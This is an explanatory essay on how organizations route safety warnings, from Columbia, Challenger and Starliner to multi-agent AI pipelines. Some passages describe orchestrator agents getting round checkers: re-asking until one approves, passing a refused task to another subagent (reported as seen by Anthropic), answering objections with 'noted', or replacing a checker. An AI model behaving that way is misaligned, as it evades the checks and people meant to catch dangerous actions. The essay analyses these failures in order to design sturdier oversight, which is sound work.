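In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how an organization's structure affects its mistakes when the people in it sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone approves it, while in what they call a polyarchy, one approval is enough. The same reasoning applies to warnings, which people forward rather than approve.

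Suppose people raise 10,000 concerns in a year, and 100 of them are about real dangers. Three reviewers judge each concern independently, and each forwards a true warning with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2. If a warning has to pass all three to reach the director, she receives 51 percent of the true warnings (0.8³) and 0.8 percent of the false ones (0.2³), or about 51 true warnings and 79 false ones. If any one reviewer can send a warning straight to her, a warning is lost only if all three reject it. She then receives 99 percent of the true warnings (1 − 0.2³) and 49 percent of the false ones (1 − 0.8³), or about 99 true warnings and 4,800 false ones.

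| Who has to forward a warning | True warnings that arrive (of 100) | False warnings that arrive (of 9,900) | Share of arriving warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three reviewers | 51 | 79 | 39% |
| At least two of the three | 90 | 1,030 | 8% |
| Any one of the three | 99 | 4,831 | 2% |
| A single reviewer working alone | 80 | 1,980 | 4% |

Most of the warnings that arrive are false under every rule, because real dangers are so rare. The two-of-three rule is a small committee, and *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares committees with the other two arrangements. Here the two-of-three rule passes on more true warnings and fewer false ones than a single reviewer does.

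The best rule for forwarding warnings depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Requiring two of three reviewers to agree, instead of all three, delivers about 38 more true warnings and 950 more false ones, or 25 false alarms for each extra true warning. Letting any one reviewer forward a warning delivers about ten more true warnings, but with nearly 400 false alarms for each. So the two-of-three committee is the best of these designs if a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but any one reviewer should be able to forward a warning if it is 1,000 times as bad.

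An organization's rules can also work differently in practice than on paper. NASA required the contractor and each level above it to approve Challenger's launch, so a refusal at any level should have been enough to stop the launch. But the engineers' objection could reach the top only if managers at Thiokol, and then at Marshall, chose to forward it.

An orchestrator can weaken a checker in a similar way by asking it repeatedly. Suppose a checker objects to a dangerous action 80 percent of the time, and its answers to repeated requests are independent. If the orchestrator can ask three times and accept the first approval, the action gets through 49 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. Anthropic saw an orchestrator try something like this when it sent a task to a second subagent after the first had refused. A pipeline should therefore record the first objection where the orchestrator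 can't remove it, and require someone else to settle it.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

If the three reviewers are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, 80 true warnings and 1,980 false ones arrive under every rule, the same as with a single reviewer.

Suppose instead that the copies act as one reviewer half the time and independently the other half. If any one copy can forward a warning, 90 true warnings get through instead of 99. If all three must agree, 66 true warnings get through instead of 51, but false warnings rise from 79 to 1,030 because the copies make the same mistakes when they act as one.

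Reviewers who all read the same summary can all miss what it leaves out. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described safety staff who had to choose between rubber-stamping the shuttle program's analyses and arguing in meetings where the other side almost always had more information. Adding reviewers to a pipeline helps more if at least one of them can open the original documents.

### An authority outside the program

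The board's main organizational remedy was an engineering authority outside the shuttle program. It would set the technical standards, be the only body that could grant exceptions to them, check independently that each shuttle was ready to launch, and decide what counted as an anomaly. Shuttle managers had withheld that label from a foam strike in October 2002. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

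The board emphasized funding because NASA had tried something similar after Challenger, when it created a safety office at headquarters. But the office had no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere, and those staff still got most of their funding from the programs they were supposed to oversee. Government auditors pointed this out in 1990, and it was still true when Columbia was lost. One safety official in Houston was supposed to give an independent assessment of his own division's work.

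For models, the board looked to three organizations:

- Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. It reports problems by more than one path and encourages minority opinions.
- SUBSAFE, which the Navy set up two months after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, has a separate organization verify that submarines meet its requirements.
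- The Aerospace Corporation writes a letter to the Air Force before each launch, stating that its own staff have verified that the rocket is ready.

The board credited Aerospace's involvement with reducing engineering errors and cited a failure rate of 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. Those figures came from an Aerospace briefing, and the gap may partly reflect differences in rockets, budgets and customers. The board also chose its model organizations for their good records. To learn how much structure contributed to those records, it would have needed to look for organizations with similar structures and bad records too. The board attributed the Navy's record partly to reactor design and crew training.

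### What became of the authority at NASA

NASA was slow to set up the authority. The Return to Flight Task Group (2004), which monitored the agency's response, reported that in January 2004 the plan was still some way from being carried out. By 2005 NASA had placed the authority in its chief engineer's office, outside the shuttle program's chain of command, and the group judged that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations.

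Seven of the group's 25 members were less satisfied and warned in the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) that assessing the recommendations one at a time could give a misleading impression of accomplishment. They said NASA had set unrealistic deadlines and cut technical corners to meet them, according to Government Executive's *Task force members rap NASA effort to return shuttle to flight* (2005). In their view, "lessons that should have been learned have not been".

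A harder test came in June 2024, when several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the space station. The flight was supposed to last eight days. Aerospace America reports that NASA and Boeing spent months testing thrusters in orbit and on the ground. In September NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts came home on another company's spacecraft in March 2025.

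NASA published its investigation of the Starliner failure in February 2026. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes the investigators' description of managers who seemed ready to bring the crew back on Starliner before hearing all the views. NASA's technical authorities were among those who felt that the managers undervalued or ignored their input. One person recalled colleagues asking, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." Scientific American adds that people outside both Boeing and the NASA program in charge of the flight felt particularly excluded.

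The authority may still have helped. According to the investigators, intervention from outside the program was needed to ensure that engineers analyzed more data before the final decision. Columbia's engineers never got the images they requested, whereas the Starliner dissenters got more analysis, and NASA did not bring the crew home on the capsule. The published findings don't show how much the authority contributed to that decision, but they show that people with a formal right to object may still have to fight to be heard.

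NASA's safety panel, which advises the agency and Congress, blamed some of the confusion on NASA's failure to formally declare a mishap or a close call during the flight. A declaration would have made NASA's safety office responsible for the investigation. Panel member Charlie Precourt said in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* that without one, it was unclear for too long who owned the risk and who could make the decision. By February 2026 NASA had classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. That month NASA announced that the panel had recommended timely declarations and still counted technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. The panel's chair, Susan Helms, was one of the seven members who had dissented in 2005.

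In a pipeline, the equivalent of an outside authority is a way for a subagent or checker to reach a person without going through the orchestrator. In the school heater example, the safety subagent could add a suspected recall directly to a list that the business manager sees beside the answer. The orchestrator could comment on the entry but not edit or remove it. The orchestrator also shouldn't be able to rewrite the checker's instructions or replace the checker after an objection, since the checker would then be as dependent on it as NASA's safety staff were on the programs that paid them.

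The entry also needs a named owner. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested stop labels that named a person who could settle the problem, but they checked only whether agents obeyed the labels, not whether that person would answer. A pipeline therefore also needs a deadline for the owner to respond and a second person who takes over if the owner misses it.

### Reporting to someone other than the boss

Aviation has a reporting channel for people who might otherwise stay silent to protect their jobs. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the TWA crew had not heard about the danger.

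In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to share safety reports between airlines. NASA runs it so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Analysts remove names before sharing a report, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

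It is hard to tell how many accidents confidential reporting has prevented in aviation. Reporting is voluntary, so a rise in reports may mean more danger or more willingness to report. Aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades. A confidential channel isn't enough by itself. NASA had an anonymous reporting system for its own staff, but the Columbia board found that they still had trouble passing dissenting opinions up the agency.

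For pipelines, sharing reports between organizations is a more useful part of the aviation system than confidentiality. If the school's retriever misses recall notices that list a heater only by part number, every other school with the same retriever has the same problem, so a report should go to the supplier and from there to the other customers. Confidentiality would do little for an agent, which has no job to protect, but the engineers who run a pipeline may need it as much as pilots do.

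In its August 2026 report, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources explains why such reports become harder to act on as agents deal with outsiders. An organization that runs every agent in a system can change or stop any of them. Organizations that share a platform depend on agreed rules, and on the open internet there may be no central authority. The department advises organizations to work out which case applies to them and where their control ends. For the school, this means finding out, before anything goes wrong, whether the company behind an outside shopping agent has anyone who will receive a warning.

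### Recording the objection and the answer

Recording a dissent helps keep a warning from being lost in a summary that presents everyone as agreeing. The Energy Department's objection to the claim about Iraq's aluminum tubes reached leaders as a recorded dissent, though the wording gave no extra weight to the department's expertise. In a pipeline, the record should show which agent objected and what evidence it had read. A two-to-one vote is a poor guide if the two subagents in the majority have read only a sales page for a heater and the third has read the laboratory report.

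Leaders at Naval Reactors also emphasize that when nobody offers a minority opinion, management has to do the critical examination itself. If Columbia's managers had followed this practice, they would have treated silence at their meetings as a reason to ask more questions. A pipeline could similarly send a decision to a separate checker when all its subagents agree, though a checker that misses the same errors as the subagents would add little.

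The person who objects also needs a reply. When someone else's request for pictures was refused, Columbia's engineers took that as the answer to their own request, and one of their emails received no reply. A pipeline can number each objection and require a recorded reply: accepted, rejected for a stated reason, or waiting for more evidence. An ordinary program can hold back the pipeline's final answer until every objection has a reply.

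The orchestrator could satisfy that program by writing "noted" every time, so a person should read a sample of the rejected objections. If the orchestrator wrongly rejects 5 percent of them, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one such mistake, though the reader still has to recognize it. A sample of ten would have only about a 40 percent chance.

### The right to stop and the duty to prove

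In early briefings, NASA told the Columbia board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem". The board found that staff seldom used the shuttle program's hazard reports and that managers sometimes disregarded safety time-outs. Engineers who worried about Columbia's tires ran their landing simulations after hours. Using their right to stop work meant confronting people who outranked them.

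In 2002 an outside task force had suggested a stronger arrangement, in which NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety group would all have to approve a launch. The board did not consider this perfect, but agreed that an independent group should be able to halt launch preparations or step in after launch.

Requiring someone's approval for a launch has an advantage over giving them a right to object, because the launch doesn't go ahead if they say nothing. Requiring proof of safety has the same advantage, because the launch doesn't go ahead if no one provides that proof. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that operations "must be proved safe", and thought that managers should have asked their engineers to prove that Columbia had not been harmed.

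In *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, Precourt draws a similar distinction between treating the capsule as safe for the return and treating it as unsafe until engineers knew how to prevent the failures from recurring. Under the second approach, NASA would have planned from the start to use another spacecraft. Some people told NASA's investigators that managers may have been thinking as they had in the shuttle years, when the crew often had no other way home. The burden of proof is easier to shift when there is an acceptable alternative.

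A pipeline can apply this rule to actions that are hard to undo. For example, the tool that orders heaters could run only if the record contains a completed recall check and no open objections. If a message gets lost, the school waits for its heaters instead of buying dangerous ones. An ordinary program should enforce the rule, because a model may treat a missing approval as a formality.

The rule will stall about one safe purchase in seven if clearances pass through three handoffs and each handoff loses 5 percent of them. The proof can also become a formality. Before the shuttle flight that came just before Columbia's last, the fuel tank project had to argue that the tank was safe, and reviewers accepted two weak slides. The ordering tool should therefore require specifics, such as the date of the recall search and the model numbers it covered, instead of a box marked "safe".

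### Too many alarms

People who hear many false alarms stop responding to them, which is called alarm fatigue. The business manager of a busy company might take ten minutes to check each warning. If a warning reaches her only when all three reviewers forward it, she would receive 130 a year and need about 22 hours to check them. If one reviewer is enough, she would receive 4,930 and need about 820 hours, or 20 working weeks.

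Suppose she has time to read only 500 of the 4,930. If she picks them at random, she will find about ten of the 100 real dangers. She would have found 51 by reading everything that passed all three reviewers. So the route that loses almost no warnings can leave her knowing about fewer real dangers, even before she gets tired and starts skipping some.

She can do better if each warning shows how many reviewers forwarded it. She could read the 130 that all three forwarded, then spend her remaining time on those that two forwarded, and she would find about 66 real dangers while still reading 500 warnings. This works only if the reviewers are reasonably independent. It also ranks last any danger that only one reviewer could recognize, so she should save some time for warnings from a reviewer who has evidence the others lack.

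Entries on a list that only grows can go unreviewed for years, as happened at NASA. In 2003 the shuttle program tracked 5,396 hazards and had granted waivers for 3,233 of the most serious kind, those that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The Columbia board called the system exceedingly difficult to manage. It also cautioned that extra layers of protection make an organization more complex and can cause new failures.

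More meetings may not help, either. During the Starliner flight, people on the ground felt overwhelmed by frequent meetings, and some still complained of being left out. In a pipeline, the volume of communication can grow much faster. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of multi-agent systems. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the department cites, found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail.

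### When waiting costs more than the risk

Even someone who reads warnings correctly shouldn't stop work for every one. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs $1,000 and a missed danger costs $30,000. If a warning has a 2 percent chance of being true, ignoring it loses $600 on average, so stopping costs more than it saves. At 39 percent, ignoring it loses $11,700 on average, so stopping is worthwhile.

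The choice changes if a $100 check can show for certain whether the 2 percent warning is true, because the company can then run the check and stop only if it finds a danger. The average cost is $120, which is $100 for the check plus a 2 percent chance of a $1,000 stop. Columbia's engineers were asking for something like this check when they requested pictures of the wing.

Pipelines can use the same order, running a quick check before stopping all work. When the safety subagent suspects a recall, it can search the manufacturer's site by part number while the other subagents keep comparing prices and only the purchase waits. If the search settles the question, the pipeline can record the result without interrupting the business manager.

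Some decisions can't wait for a slow escalation. The Columbia board found that a rescue might have been possible if managers had recognized the damage before the seventh day of the flight, so even a perfect report on the tenth day would probably have come too late. More time also doesn't always resolve the uncertainty. After months of tests and an investigation, NASA still did not know the root cause of Starliner's thruster failures. Whoever is responsible for a warning therefore needs to know when the decision is due and what will happen if the evidence is still unclear by then, for example that the school will rent heaters for the winter.

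### Testing the route

In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board predicted that NASA's vigilance after the accident would fade, as it had before, and that the agency would resist some of the organizational changes the board recommended. The board therefore asked NASA to report to Congress every year on its progress in making those changes.

Engineers can test a pipeline's warning route much more often than an organization can test its own. They can plant a fictional recall notice in a test copy of the system and check whether the warning reaches the right person. Twenty successful trials would be encouraging but not conclusive, since a route that loses 14 percent of warnings would still deliver all 20 about 5 percent of the time. The engineers should also plant harmless notices that resemble recalls, because a pipeline that raises an alarm for everything would pass the first test.
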